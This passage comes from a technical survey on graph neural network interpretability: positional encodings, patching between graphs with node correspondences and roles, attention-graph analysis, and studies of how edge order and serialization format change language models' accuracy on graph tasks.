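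### Nodes that share an encoding

The random-walk encoding describes a node's surroundings but does not identify the node, because interchangeable nodes always have the same encoding. In the ZINC validation set, Dwivedi and colleagues found 30 molecules that each had 24 atoms but only 21 different encodings at $k = 24$. In one molecule they plotted, the share of different encodings was 71%. In their plots, atoms with the same encoding were interchangeable.

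*Enhancing the Utility of Higher-Order Information in Relational Learning* (2025) claims that nodes have different encodings whenever their surroundings within $k$ steps differ, which is too strong because a walk that returns to its start in $k$ steps gets at most $k/2$ steps away. On a chain of nine nodes, nodes 4 and 5 have the same return probabilities up to step 4, although eight nodes lie within four steps of node 4 and all nine lie within four steps of node 5. Their return probabilities first differ at step 6.

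Longer walks do not always help. Consider the squares of a 4×4 board, with an edge between any two squares in the same row or column. This graph and another known as the Shrikhande graph both have 16 nodes of degree 6, and in both, any two nodes have exactly two neighbours in common. Therefore

$$A^2 = 4I + 2J,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of ones. Every higher power of $A$ is then a combination of $A$, $I$ and $J$ with the same coefficients in both graphs, so all 32 nodes have the same return probabilities at every step. But the six neighbours of a node form two triangles in the board graph and a six-node cycle in the Shrikhande graph. In a graph made of both as separate components, nodes that are not interchangeable would share an encoding for any $k$. In their work on spectral invariants, Zhang and colleagues prove a more general limit. Models that use the common spectral distances between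 nodes, including those based on random walks, are strictly weaker than 3-WL, a stronger version of the Weisfeiler–Lehman test that labels tuples of nodes.

An experimenter therefore can't use the encoding in place of a node correspondence. After the edge 2–7 joins the two four-node cycles a second time, nodes 2 and 4 are interchangeable and have equal encodings. In the original graph, only node 4 of the two is an end of the bridge. No rule based on encodings can determine which of the two nodes in the edited graph corresponds to the original node 4, but the correspondence is known from the edit itself.

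A node's role is also hard to read from single values. The probability that a random walk returns to its starting node after two steps is only 0.1 among 11 nodes that are all joined to one another, but 0.5 deep inside a long chain. *Structure-Aware Message Passing on Petri Nets through Directed Walks and Incidence Diffusion* (2026) nevertheless takes high return probabilities at all lengths as a sign that a node lies in a dense cluster.

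### Shortest-path distances as attention biases

The off-diagonal entries of the random-walk matrices also encode the distances between nodes. As *Transformers Meet Directed Graphs* (2023) points out, the shortest-path distance is the smallest number of steps in which a walk has a nonzero probability of arriving. The paper also warns that in directed graphs some nodes may be unreachable from others. Return probabilities have a related problem in these graphs, since they are all zero at any node that is not on a directed cycle.

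*Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?* (Ying, Cai and colleagues, 2021) presents Graphormer, a graph transformer that uses the distance directly. Graphormer fills the matrix $B$ in the attention formula with learned biases, one for each distance and a special value for pairs of nodes that no path joins. All layers share these biases.

A single edit can change many of these biases. Deleting the bridge 4–5 separates the two cycles, so 16 of the 28 node pairs switch to the special value. Adding 2–7 shortens the distance for five pairs, and adding the control edge 1–3 shortens it for only one. An edit can also affect all nodes in the first layer. Graphormer gives each node a learned vector for its degree, so adding 2–7 changes the vectors of nodes 2 and 7, and every node attends to both.

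*Shortest Path Networks for Graph Property Prediction* (2022) describes a cut-off $M$ beyond which all distances share one bias. An edit that changes distances only within that range changes no biases, so the experimenter should count changed biases rather than changed distances. With an unrealistically small cut-off of 2, for example, the edges 2–7 and 1–3 would each change the bias of only one pair.

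Because the biases enter every layer, even patching all nodes at a middle layer may not restore the donor's answer, as with edges in message passing. To separate the routes, we can replace only the distance matrix and keep the degree vectors fixed, or do the reverse. We can also replace the biases in one layer at a time to find out where the network uses distance. Whenever we replace distances or their biases, the new entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ must come from the entry for $\pi(i)$ and $\pi(j)$ in the donor graph.

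Attribution patching can also score every changed bias, and it does not require a gradient through the distances, which are whole numbers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) did need gradients for the edges themselves for their attacks, and they obtained them by interpolating between the biases of neighbouring whole-number distances.

If edges have features, Graphormer averages a learned function of them along one shortest path between two nodes, and the choice among tied paths is arbitrary. In a four-node cycle, for example, opposite nodes have two shortest paths, and the software picks one. If the edge features on the two paths differ, renumbering the nodes could change the bias. The experimenter should store the chosen paths and reuse them wherever they are still shortest after the edit.

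Graphormer also adds a *virtual node* that is linked to all others and has its own bias. The node's final state represents the whole graph. Every graph has this node, so an experimenter can patch it between any two graphs, but a patch after the last layer would simply transfer the donor's answer.

Other distances can make a task almost trivial. Graphormer-GD, from *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* (2023), adds the *resistance distance*, which is the electrical resistance between two nodes when every edge is a 1-ohm resistor. The ends of a bridge have a resistance of exactly 1, because current has no other route. Adding edge 2–7 lowers the resistance between nodes 4 and 5 to 0.75, while adding edge 1–3 leaves it at 1. Such a network can read the answer from one attention bias, so patching would find the component that reads that bias but would not find a search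 for cycles.

### Random node identifiers

Of these encodings, only raw eigenvectors can separate interchangeable nodes. Another way to separate them is to give each node an identifier. The row number would work, but *Balancing Symmetry and Efficiency in Graph Flow Matching* (2026) notes that it imposes an order that graphs do not have. The usual alternative is to draw random numbers for each node. Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026), in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, show that if we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal bins and draw one number for each of $N$ nodes, all nodes land in different bins with probability at least $1 - N^2/M$. For 20 nodes and 40,000 bins, this probability is at least 99%. They also prove that message-passing networks with such features can approximate any measurable equivariant function on graphs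 of a fixed size, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

With these identifiers, the network loses exact invariance. It is still equivariant if the identifiers move with the nodes, but drawing new ones can change the output for the same graph, and only the output's probability distribution stays the same.

Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, tested whether training removes this dependence. They gave each node 64 random features, redrew them throughout training, and measured agreement, the share of 10,000 draws in which a network predicted its most common label for a graph. The networks did not become invariant, and in most cases agreement fell as training went on. On some two-class tasks it approached 0.5, the lowest possible value. Penalizing differences in the last layer raised agreement, sometimes to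 1. However, label agreement is a weak standard for patching, because the logits can still vary.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also prove that if no layer's output depends on the identifiers' values, the network can compute nothing more than a network without identifiers. So a network that benefits from identifiers must have hidden states that depend on which ones were drawn, even if its output does not. Suppose a network detects triangles by passing identifiers along edges for two layers and checking in the third whether a node receives its own identifier back. On the three-town triangle, this works with any draw. But if we patch in town 1's layer 2 state from a run with different identifiers, town 1 holds its identifier from that run while its neighbours send back the one from the original run. Town 1 then no longer detects the triangle, even though both runs used the same graph.

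The two runs must therefore share identifiers, so each recipient node $v$ gets the identifier of $\pi(v)$. Setting the same random seed is not enough, because the software assigns numbers by row and the two files may list the nodes in different orders. Unmatched nodes need newly drawn identifiers. The experimenter should repeat the patch with many draws and report the mean and spread.

*On the Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs* (2021) describes an exact alternative that runs the network once per node, with that node marked with a 1, and averages the results. Each activation then belongs to a marked node and a receiving node, and patching has to match both.

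### Comparing the encodings

| Encoding | Arbitrary choice | Inputs one edge can change | Nodes it tells apart | Hold fixed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian eigenvectors | signs, and bases for repeated eigenvalues | all nodes | often even interchangeable ones | stored eigenvectors, aligned after an edit |
| Return probabilities up to step $k$ | none | nodes within $k/2$ steps | many, but never interchangeable ones | $k$, and the values when testing edges alone |
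| Shortest-path biases | none, except paths for edge features | any pair of nodes | no interchangeable ones | distances in all layers when testing another route, and stored paths |
| Random identifiers | the draw | none | all, with high probability | each node's identifier |

Random identifiers have the advantage of not depending on the edges, so two graphs that differ by one edge remain a minimal pair at the input, and in a message-passing network the earlier limits on how far an edit spreads still apply. Return probabilities avoid the repeated draws, but the edit then changes the input at several nodes. Many models also combine encodings. GRIT, one of the transformers that Foth and colleagues attacked, uses random-walk probabilities for nodes and pairs and also rescales node states by degree in every layer, so an edit can still change the degrees when the encodings are held fixed.

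## Combining results across nodes and across graphs

With a node correspondence, an experimenter can patch between two graphs, but the effects from one pair are noisy. Averaging over many pairs requires knowing which nodes to group together across unrelated graphs. Language-model researchers face the same problem when their prompts differ in length, and their solution is a useful starting point for graphs.

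### Labelling tokens by meaning

Haklay and colleagues label the parts of each prompt with a *schema*, a list of named spans that every prompt in the data set contains. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the span for the event, although one has more tokens than the other. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each prompt, estimate the effect of every connection at every token position. This includes connections that carry information between tokens, for which they patch one token's query, key or value vector, recompute the attention head's output and multiply the change by the gradient.
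2. Assign every token to a span.
3. Add up the scores that belong to the same connection between the same spans, and average the totals over the prompts.
4. Build the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the connection with the highest absolute score that leads into a component already in the circuit.
5. To test the circuit on a prompt, expand each span back into its tokens and ablate all connections outside the circuit.

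If $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level connections in prompt $x$ that belong to the span-level connection $e$, and $g_x$ is their score, step 3 computes

$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e').$$

Haklay and colleagues tested the method on the indirect-object task, a year-comparison task and a test of gender bias in interpreting pronouns, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. The circuits matched the full model's predictions at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position, partly because a circuit that ignores position must include each connection at every token or at none.

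A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also wrote schemas and applied them to the prompts. Its schemas worked better when it was told which tokens most influenced the model under study. Without this information, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while the human-designed schema separated the first two digits from the last two, which matter most in this task. Small circuits built on Claude's coarser schema were less faithful.

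A schema's spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, because attention in these models only carries information forward through the text. Haklay and colleagues therefore needed separate schemas for prompts that mention the indirect object first and those that mention the subject first.

Schemas solve only the averaging problem. Patching still matches tokens by index within a pair, so *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) keeps the clean and corrupted prompts at the same token length in all four of its tasks.

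### From spans to node roles

For graphs, the node correspondence $\pi$ matches nodes within a pair, and a *node role* groups them across pairs. A role is a description that nodes in different graphs can share, such as "source" or "two steps from the source". If $\rho_G(v)$ is the role of node $v$ in pair $G$ and $e_G(v)$ is the effect of patching that node, the counterpart of the formula above is

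$$s_r = \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{G \in D_r}\ \sum_{v:\ \rho_G(v) = r} e_G(v),$$

where $D_r$ contains the pairs that have at least one node with role $r$. MINAR's average over all nodes amounts to giving every node the same role.

The inner sum estimates the effect of patching the whole group, and dividing it by the group's size gives the average effect per node. This difference matters more for graphs than for text because a graph may have one source and 30 nodes next to it. Each message needs a sender role and a receiver role. Roles don't have to follow a fixed order, since messages can travel both ways along an undirected edge.

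An edit can change a node's role. For example, adding the edge 2–7 to the two four-node cycles joined by the bridge 4–5 made nodes 2 and 4 interchangeable. The experimenter should therefore assign roles in one graph of each pair, such as the clean one, and use $\pi$ to carry them over to the other.

### Choosing the roles

If node 4 of this eight-node graph is the source, different definitions produce the following groups:

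| Definition of role | Groups |
|---|---|
| Source flag | {4}, {1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8} |
| Steps from the source | {4}, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 6, 8}, {7} |
| Colours after one round | {4}, {5}, {1, 3}, {2, 6, 7, 8} |
| Colours after two rounds | {4}, {5}, {1, 3}, {2}, {6, 8}, {7} |
| Automorphism classes | {4}, {5}, {1, 3}, {2}, {6, 8}, {7} |

*Task flags* are marks that the task puts on nodes. They are easy to match across graphs but usually too coarse. For example, a source flag divides a 200-node graph into groups of 1 and 199. Finding bridges and finding articulation points are tasks with no such flags.

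Distance from the source suits shortest-path networks because it matches the step at which information first reaches a node. In the two-layer network of He and colleagues, the test loss covers only nodes within two steps of the source, so three groups are enough. But grouping by distance can combine nodes that do different things. In the table, it puts node 5, at the far end of the bridge, in the same group as nodes 1 and 3. In the earlier shortest-path example, $a$ and $b$ were both one step from the source, but patching $a$ had an effect of 1 and patching $b$ had none, so their average of one half describes neither node. A finer role could record whether a node lies on the shortest path to the target. Distance can also be too fine in graphs with long paths, because few graphs have a node 37 steps from the source. The experimenter can then merge all distances beyond some limit.

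An *automorphism class* contains nodes that are interchangeable within one graph. If an automorphism preserves both graphs of a pair and respects the correspondence, patching any node in a class has the same effect on a whole-graph output, so one patch per class is enough. These classes are usually too fine for combining results across graphs, because almost all large graphs have no automorphism except the identity, which makes every node its own class. The classes also have no names that carry over from one graph to another.

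*Colour refinement*, the relabelling procedure behind the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, offers a range of options between these extremes. Each node starts with a label, or colour, that represents its features, and each round updates the colour using those of its neighbours. The same rule applies to every graph, so colours can be compared across graphs. More rounds take in more of a node's surroundings. In a message-passing network, nodes with the same colour after $\ell$ rounds have the same state after $\ell$ layers, provided the initial colours include all node features and the update rule uses edge features.

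Too many rounds give almost every node in an irregular graph its own colour. If edges have random lengths, one round can do this, so grouping the lengths into ranges or leaving them out may be better. Colours can also be too coarse. No number of rounds separates the ends of the chord 2–5 in the six-node cycle from the ends of the bridge 2–5 between two triangles, although a network with node positions or Laplacian encodings may distinguish them.

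Even without such features, nodes with the same colour can have different patching effects. In the six-node cycle and the two triangles without the extra edge, all nodes have equal states, but overwriting one node makes it different from the rest. In a triangle, the overwritten node's two neighbours are connected to each other, so after two more layers each has also received a changed message from the other. In the six-node cycle they are not connected, so this does not happen. Attribution patching cannot detect this difference when the output describes the whole graph, because it takes its gradients from the unpatched run, in which the symmetry between these nodes is intact.

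If the effects within a role differ widely or have opposite signs, the role is probably too coarse. If splitting a role leaves the average effects unchanged, the finer roles are unnecessary. The experimenter should choose the roles on one set of graphs and check them on another, because with enough colours some roles will look different by chance.

### What an average over nodes hides

Suppose we patch three connections at every node of a 200-node graph and measure the following effects:

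| Connection | Effects | Signed mean | Mean absolute effect | Largest absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1 at one node, 0 elsewhere | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Q | +1 at one node, −1 at another, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| R | +0.01 at every node | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The signed mean makes Q look irrelevant and shrinks P's effect by a factor of 200. It also ranks R highest, although R never changes the output by more than 0.01.

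Dividing by 200 does not change the ranking if all graphs are the same size. If sizes vary, dividing by the number of nodes gives small graphs more influence, because an effect of 1 at one node contributes 0.25 in a four-node graph but 0.005 in a 200-node graph. He and colleagues note that other pooling operations could replace their mean. A sum would remove the dependence on size, but R would still score 2 and P only 1.

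Haklay and colleagues found that many small effects can also outrank one large effect in language models. They ranked connections for the indirect-object task by the sum of absolute scores over positions, and again by the largest absolute score. The top 1% of the two rankings differed in 17.5% of entries, compared with 3.6% for rankings made by the same method on different subsets of the data.

Averaging by role solves the problem for P if the affected node always has the same role. For example, if that node is always the source, the average for the source role is 1. Averaging by role separates Q's two effects only if the two nodes have different roles, because signed effects within a role can still cancel. They can also cancel within a span in Haklay and colleagues' formula. It is therefore best to report the signed and absolute averages side by side.

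Some corruptions are likely to give different nodes' contributions opposite signs. In the shortest-path study by He and colleagues, flipping the starting values changes them by +1000 at the source and −1000 at every other node. Wherever the gradients have the same sign, the source's contribution cancels part of the others'. MINAR still found the known circuit, but averaging the source and the other nodes separately would show how much cancels.

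Averaging can also miss effects that appear only when several nodes change together. Suppose a source $s$ has two routes to $t$, through $a$ and through $b$, and all four edges have length 1. In the corrupted graph, $s$–$a$ and $s$–$b$ have length 9. In the exact Bellman–Ford algorithm, copying the corrupted state of $a$ into the clean run after step 1 leaves $t$ at distance 2, because the route through $b$ still has length 2. The same holds for $b$, so both effects and their average are 0. Copying both states raises the distance to 10. Experimenters should therefore patch all nodes of a role at once as well as one at a time.

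### How much cancels in language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) measured how much attribution scores cancel when summed across token positions in five Pythia language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". For each connection, the study compared the size of the signed sum with the sum of the absolute scores. Over 75 runs, the signed sum was 87–93% of the absolute sum, so 7–13% cancelled.

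This figure does not carry over to graphs. The clean and corrupted prompts differed only in the repeated part, so only five positions could have nonzero scores, and 64–74% of the absolute total was at the position where the model makes its prediction. If a share $p$ of the absolute total is at one position, the rest can cancel at most an equal amount, so the signed totals keep at least $2p - 1$ of the absolute total. For these models, that minimum is 28–48%. Scores spread evenly over 200 nodes could cancel completely.

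The figure also measures something different from the 17.1% that Haklay and colleagues found for cancellation in the indirect-object task. Their figure is the share of top-ranked connections that changed, and a small loss in the total can change a ranking considerably if many connections have similar scores.

An experimenter can compute the retained share for a graph network from the scores at individual nodes before pooling them:

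$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\sum_{e} \big|\sum_{v} s_e(v)\big|}{\sum_{e} \sum_{v} |s_e(v)|},$$

where $s_e(v)$ is the score of connection $e$ at node $v$. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also suggests a check on the code. Adding up its scores for individual positions reproduced the scores from an earlier run that had never separated them. Scores separated by node should pass the same test.

### Attention graphs

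Instead of averaging patching effects, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, summarize how much each node attends to every other node. They average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, then multiply the results across layers. For two layers,

$$A_{\text{total}} = A_2 A_1, \qquad A_\ell = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{\ell,h},$$

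where $A_{\ell,h}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. The product accounts for indirect routes. If each town on the three-town road divides its attention equally between itself and its neighbours in both layers, town 1 gives town 3 a total weight of $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$, although no edge joins them.

El and colleagues trained models with one or two layers and one or two heads to classify the nodes of seven graphs. The graphs are two citation networks (Cora and Citeseer), two networks of Wikipedia articles (Chameleon and Squirrel), and three networks of university web pages (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin). They compared models that attend only to neighbours, models that attend to all nodes, and models that attend to all nodes with a bias towards nearby ones.

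The comparison between attention and the input graph used only the strongest attention links, about as many as the graph has edges. The F1 score measured how well these links matched the edges, with 100% meaning they were identical. The biased models scored 28–86% and the unbiased models less than 4%.

The unbiased models' low scores are unsurprising, because El and colleagues describe them as using the edges in neither the attention formula nor a mask. On Cora, randomly chosen links would score about 0.14%, and the unbiased models scored 0.13–0.38%. Most of the biased models' scores fell with a second layer. This drop comes partly from the method, since multiplying two matrices creates links between nodes two steps apart even when each layer follows the edges exactly.

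In the unbiased models, a few nodes received strong attention from all the others. El and colleagues call them *reference nodes* and suggest that the model classifies each node by comparing it with them. The biased two-layer models mostly attended from each node to itself. Both kinds reached similar accuracy on the web-page networks despite these different attention patterns, which El and colleagues take as evidence that they use different algorithms. The unbiased models were less accurate on the Wikipedia networks. On Chameleon, for example, the unbiased model with one layer and one head reached 49%, compared with 57% for the biased model.

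Attention weights alone can't show that the model uses either algorithm. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a node with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero contributes nothing. Later layers can also cancel what a head adds or leave it unused. If all nodes give a reference node the same weight, it adds the same vector to each of them, which doesn't distinguish one class from another. A comparison would have to depend on differences between the weights, and reducing the weights to strong and weak links discards most of those differences.

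The product also leaves out the path that carries each node's state around the attention heads to the next layer. El and colleagues acknowledge that the product may miss nonlinear interactions between layers, and that averaging the heads may oversimplify what the heads do. Haklay and colleagues raise a similar doubt about language-model studies that infer connections from strong attention.

Patching could test the reference-node hypothesis. The experimenter would replace a reference node's value vector with one from a run in which that node has different features, keep all attention weights fixed, and count how many other nodes change class. A second test would replace the node's key vector instead, which changes other nodes' attention weights on it. Repeating both tests on randomly chosen nodes would show whether the reference nodes have unusually large effects.

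An attention graph describes a single input graph, so combining several of them again requires roles. For roles $r$ and $q$, the average attention that nodes in $r$ give to all nodes in $q$ is

$$B_{rq} = \frac{1}{|r|} \sum_{i \in r} \sum_{j \in q} (A_{\text{total}})_{ij}.$$

Each row of $B$ sums to 1 if the roles cover all nodes. Under uniform attention, $B_{rq}$ would equal the share of nodes that have role $q$, so the experimenter should compare $B_{rq}$ with that share before averaging over graphs. Otherwise a common role would appear to attract attention simply because many nodes have it.

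## How edge order changes a language model's answers

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, so before it can answer a question about a graph, somebody has to write the graph out as text. This step, *serialization*, brings back the arbitrary choices that equivariant networks avoid. Herbst and colleagues separate them as follows:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Node labels | any numbering of the nodes |
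| Data structure | edge list, adjacency list or adjacency matrix |
| Order | which edge, node or neighbour comes first, which endpoint of an edge comes first, and whether an edge appears once or in both directions |
| Syntax | a plain sentence, JSON (a common data format) or Python code |

Take the two four-node cycles joined by the bridge 4–5. Here are two edge lists of this graph, with the same labels:

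- sorted: (1, 2), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (5, 6), (5, 8), (6, 7), (7, 8)
- shuffled: (8, 7), (3, 4), (6, 5), (1, 2), (6, 7), (5, 4), (3, 2), (5, 8), (4, 1)

Node 5 has the neighbours 4, 6 and 8. Its three edges are next to each other in the sorted list. In the shuffled list they are in positions 3, 6 and 8, and a reader has to check all nine pairs to be sure of finding them. Sorting helps some nodes less than others, because a list that gives each edge once puts it under its lower-numbered endpoint. For example, the edges of node 4 are in positions 2, 4 and 5 of the sorted list. An adjacency list has a line for each node, such as "node 4 is connected to (1, 3, 5)", so each node's neighbours stay together whatever the order of the lines.

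Even this small graph has $9! \times 2^9$, or about 186 million, edge lists for each labeling. It has 5,040 distinct labelings, so about 940 billion texts can describe it in a single syntax.

Herbst and colleagues argue that node labels and edge order should affect a model differently. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change the amount of work, so a model that runs a correct algorithm should show no systematic trend. Changing the data structure or the edge order changes how much searching the algorithm needs, so accuracy gaps may persist even in capable models.

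Sorting the list after renumbering makes the separation imperfect. Renumbering every node $i$ of the eight-node graph as $9-i$ is an automorphism, so the sorted list is the same text as before. But the old node 4 is now node 5, and its three edges have moved together.

### Six models and 49 tasks

Herbst and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 49 tasks from the Erdős benchmark, with 100 graphs per task. Two are general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Two more, G1-3B and G1-7B, are versions of those Qwen models that other researchers trained on Erdős problems, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The last two, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, have no special training on graphs. All models ran at temperature 0, which removes random sampling, so a changed answer should come from the changed prompt. The study took over 1.5 million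 model runs.

Training on graphs greatly improves accuracy. On the benchmark's own prompts, Qwen averaged 24% (3B) and 34% (7B) over 47 of the tasks, while G1 averaged 63% (3B) and 69% (7B).

To test the effect of the labels, Herbst and colleagues gave each graph ten random relabellings and sorted its edges afterwards. They measured how much each model's average accuracy changed from the original prompts, and how much its numerical answers for the same graph varied across the ten relabellings. G1's accuracy changed more than Qwen's, but its numerical answers varied less.

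Bipartite matching shows how both can be true. A *bipartite* graph has two sides, and every edge joins one side to the other. The task is to pair up as many nodes as possible along the edges. In every Erdős problem of this kind, one side is labelled $1, \dots, x$ and the other $x+1, \dots, n$. A model trained on these problems can learn to tell a node's side from its label, and random relabelling breaks this shortcut.

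The spread of numerical answers usually fell as accuracy rose, since a model that computes the right number gives the same number every time. Herbst and colleagues therefore attribute most of G1's greater consistency to better reasoning rather than general invariance. In the hardest group of tasks, the spread sometimes fell without a meaningful gain in accuracy, as would happen if a model gave much the same wrong answer to every version of a problem.

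The graphs in the accuracy comparison also differ slightly in edge order. Erdős lists edges in breadth-first order from node 1, whereas the relabelled graphs had sorted lists. However, sorting alone left accuracy close to the original, so the change in order probably explains little of the difference in accuracy.

### Scattered neighbours and doubled edges

Shuffling the edge list reduced G1's accuracy more than that of the other models. The following results for G1-7B are averages over ten shuffles. In the first column, edges are grouped by first endpoint and shuffled within each group.

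| Task | Grouped edge list (%) | Shuffled edge list (%) | Shuffled adjacency list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List a node's neighbours | 98.5 | 84.7 | 96.2 |
| Find a shortest path | 70.1 | 49.0 | 69.8 |
| Count connected components | 84.8 | 61.0 | 66.3 |
| Count edges | 96.4 | 87.5 | 14.3 |
| Match a bipartite graph | 78.4 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

In the first two tasks, a model has to look up neighbours. Scattering the edges lowers scores by 14 and 21 points, and using an adjacency list recovers nearly all of the loss, even with its lines and neighbours shuffled. The extra searching that scattered edges require explains this better than unfamiliarity with the format does, because G1 trained on edge lists and should find the adjacency list less familiar.

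Counting edges requires no lookup, and shuffling the edges lowers accuracy by only 9 points. The adjacency list lowers it far more because each edge appears on two lines. Accuracy also falls when an edge list gives every edge in both directions, from 96.4% to 16.7% for G1-7B, from 93.3% to 71.8% for gpt-oss-20B, and from 89.9% to 83.7% for gpt-oss-120B. The study's example prompt explains that each edge appears twice, and halving a count is little extra work, so G1-7B seems to have learned to count pairs in one particular format.

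On the matching task, the full shuffle lowers G1-7B to 7.9% even though the labels on each side are still consecutive, so consecutive labels alone were not enough for it to find the answer. When each edge is written with its lower-numbered endpoint first, the first number always belongs to one side and the second to the other. The full shuffle presumably mixes the endpoints too, which would remove this clue. The same shuffle lowers gpt-oss-120B from 95.6% to 69.7%, but it scores 92.6% with a shuffled adjacency list. It can evidently solve the problem when each node's neighbours are listed together, whereas G1-7B cannot.

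Adjacency matrices often caused sizable losses too. The matrix for a graph with $n$ nodes has $n^2$ entries, most of them zeros if the graph is sparse, and finding an edge requires counting along a row.

### Four ways to write the same edges

Herbst and colleagues tested the effect of syntax by comparing the benchmark's plain text with JSON and with code for two Python libraries, NetworkX and PyTorch Geometric. G1-7B had trained on the plain text and was most accurate with it on 28 of the 49 tasks. Qwen-7B was most accurate with JSON on 24 tasks. gpt-oss-120B averaged 88% accuracy with every format except PyTorch Geometric, which generally gave poor results.

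PyTorch Geometric code is more than a different syntax. It lists the first endpoints of all edges and then all the second endpoints. The sorted list above would become

$$\begin{aligned}
&1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 3,\ 4,\ 5,\ 5,\ 6,\ 7\\
&2,\ 4,\ 3,\ 4,\ 5,\ 6,\ 8,\ 7,\ 8
\end{aligned}$$

To find the edges that start at node 5, a model has to locate 5 in positions 6 and 7 of the first row, then count to the same positions in the second. Herbst and colleagues suggest that this explains the poor results. Their example also lists every edge in both directions, which would add the counting problem described above.

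They summarized the effect of format by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the four formats, averaged over tasks:

| Model | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3B | 5.98 |
| Qwen-7B | 5.86 |
| G1-3B | 9.69 |
| G1-7B | 10.51 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5.41 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.45 |

Most of G1's variation comes from PyTorch Geometric. Herbst and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the models specialists in the training format. The edge-counting results fit this conclusion, but the table exaggerates the contrast because a model that is right only a third of the time has less accuracy to lose. As a share of average accuracy on the original prompts, the change is 25% and 17% for the two Qwen models and about 15% for both G1 models, so fine-tuning did not make the models more sensitive to format in relative terms.

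Fine-tuning made answers vary less across relabellings because the models got better at the tasks. It also made unfamiliar edge orders and formats hurt performance more, because the training problems always used the same order and format. Rewarding correct answers does not penalize a shortcut that works on every training problem.

### Breadth-first, depth-first and random lists

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, compared edge lists in random order with lists that follow a breadth-first or depth-first search through the graph. For the eight-node graph, the two searches could give these lists:

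- breadth-first: (1, 2), (1, 4), (2, 3), (4, 3), (4, 5), (5, 6), (5, 8), (6, 7), (8, 7)
- depth-first: (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 1), (4, 5), (5, 6), (6, 7), (7, 8), (8, 5)

Averaged over five styles of prompt, accuracy was:

| Task | Random (%) | Depth-first (%) | Breadth-first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two nodes connected? | 78.36 | 85.21 | 89.43 |
| Does the graph have a cycle? | 64.50 | 67.93 | 72.71 |

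Putting edges in breadth-first or depth-first order requires searching the graph, so a model given the ordered list has part of the connectivity task done for it. Within a connected component, each pair after the first contains a node that has already appeared, so a reader can keep one growing group of nodes and start a new group only when a pair shares no node with it. In the shuffled list at the start of this section, the first four pairs form four separate groups, which the reader has to remember and merge later.

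The benefit also depends on whether the model can do the task. On cycle detection without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 52.14% with the depth-first list, a relative gain of 0.68% over random order. Adding a few examples raised the depth-first score to 73.21%, a relative gain of 12.01% over random order.

Herbst and colleagues summarize the study as generally finding that breadth-first lists work better on local tasks and depth-first lists work better on tasks that require an overview of the graph. Ge and colleagues also found gains in classifying scientific papers in citation networks. Listing edges by PageRank, a measure of how central a node is, raised accuracy from 70.00% to 75.33% on Cora and from 72.00% to 82.67% on Pubmed. In these tasks the model identifies a paper's topic, so edge order matters even when the question is not about the graph's structure.

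### Letting a second model choose the order

In *GraphSOS*, Chu, Xue and colleagues (2025) shuffled the nodes and edges of each graph ten times and tested Qwen 2.5, LLaMA 3 and two models adapted to graphs, GraphGPT and GraphWiz. The accuracy of all four models varied considerably with the order on Cora and on questions about a network of films.

Their remedy is a small module that chooses an order before the language model sees the graph:

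1. Write the graph out in ten random orders.
2. Use BERT, an older language model, to turn each version and the question into vectors.
3. Compare the question's vector with the ten others, and pass on the version with the highest score.

Training kept the main language model fixed and used its error on the correct answer as the signal for the module. In an ablation test with LLaMA 3, the module improved accuracy on all six data sets. For example, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 70.5% on Cora, from 89.8% to 92.7% on cycle detection and from 83.3% to 89.6% on the film questions. The module also reduced the variation between shuffles.

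The gains are modest, perhaps because the module mostly chooses between lists that all scatter a node's neighbours. Ten random orders of a graph with 30 edges will almost never include a sorted or breadth-first list. Sorting the edges needs no training and makes the model's answer exactly independent of their original order, since every shuffle of a given labelled graph leads to the same text. The answer can still depend on how the nodes are labelled.

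Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in larger models of the same family, while Herbst and colleagues concluded that larger models are more robust. These results conflict less than they seem to, because in the second study the two Qwen models are almost equally sensitive to format, and the clear improvement is in gpt-oss-120B. The gpt-oss models differ from Qwen in training as well as size, and they reason at length before answering, which lets them reorganize a list. All the models named in either study date from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for newer models.

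### The order of node texts

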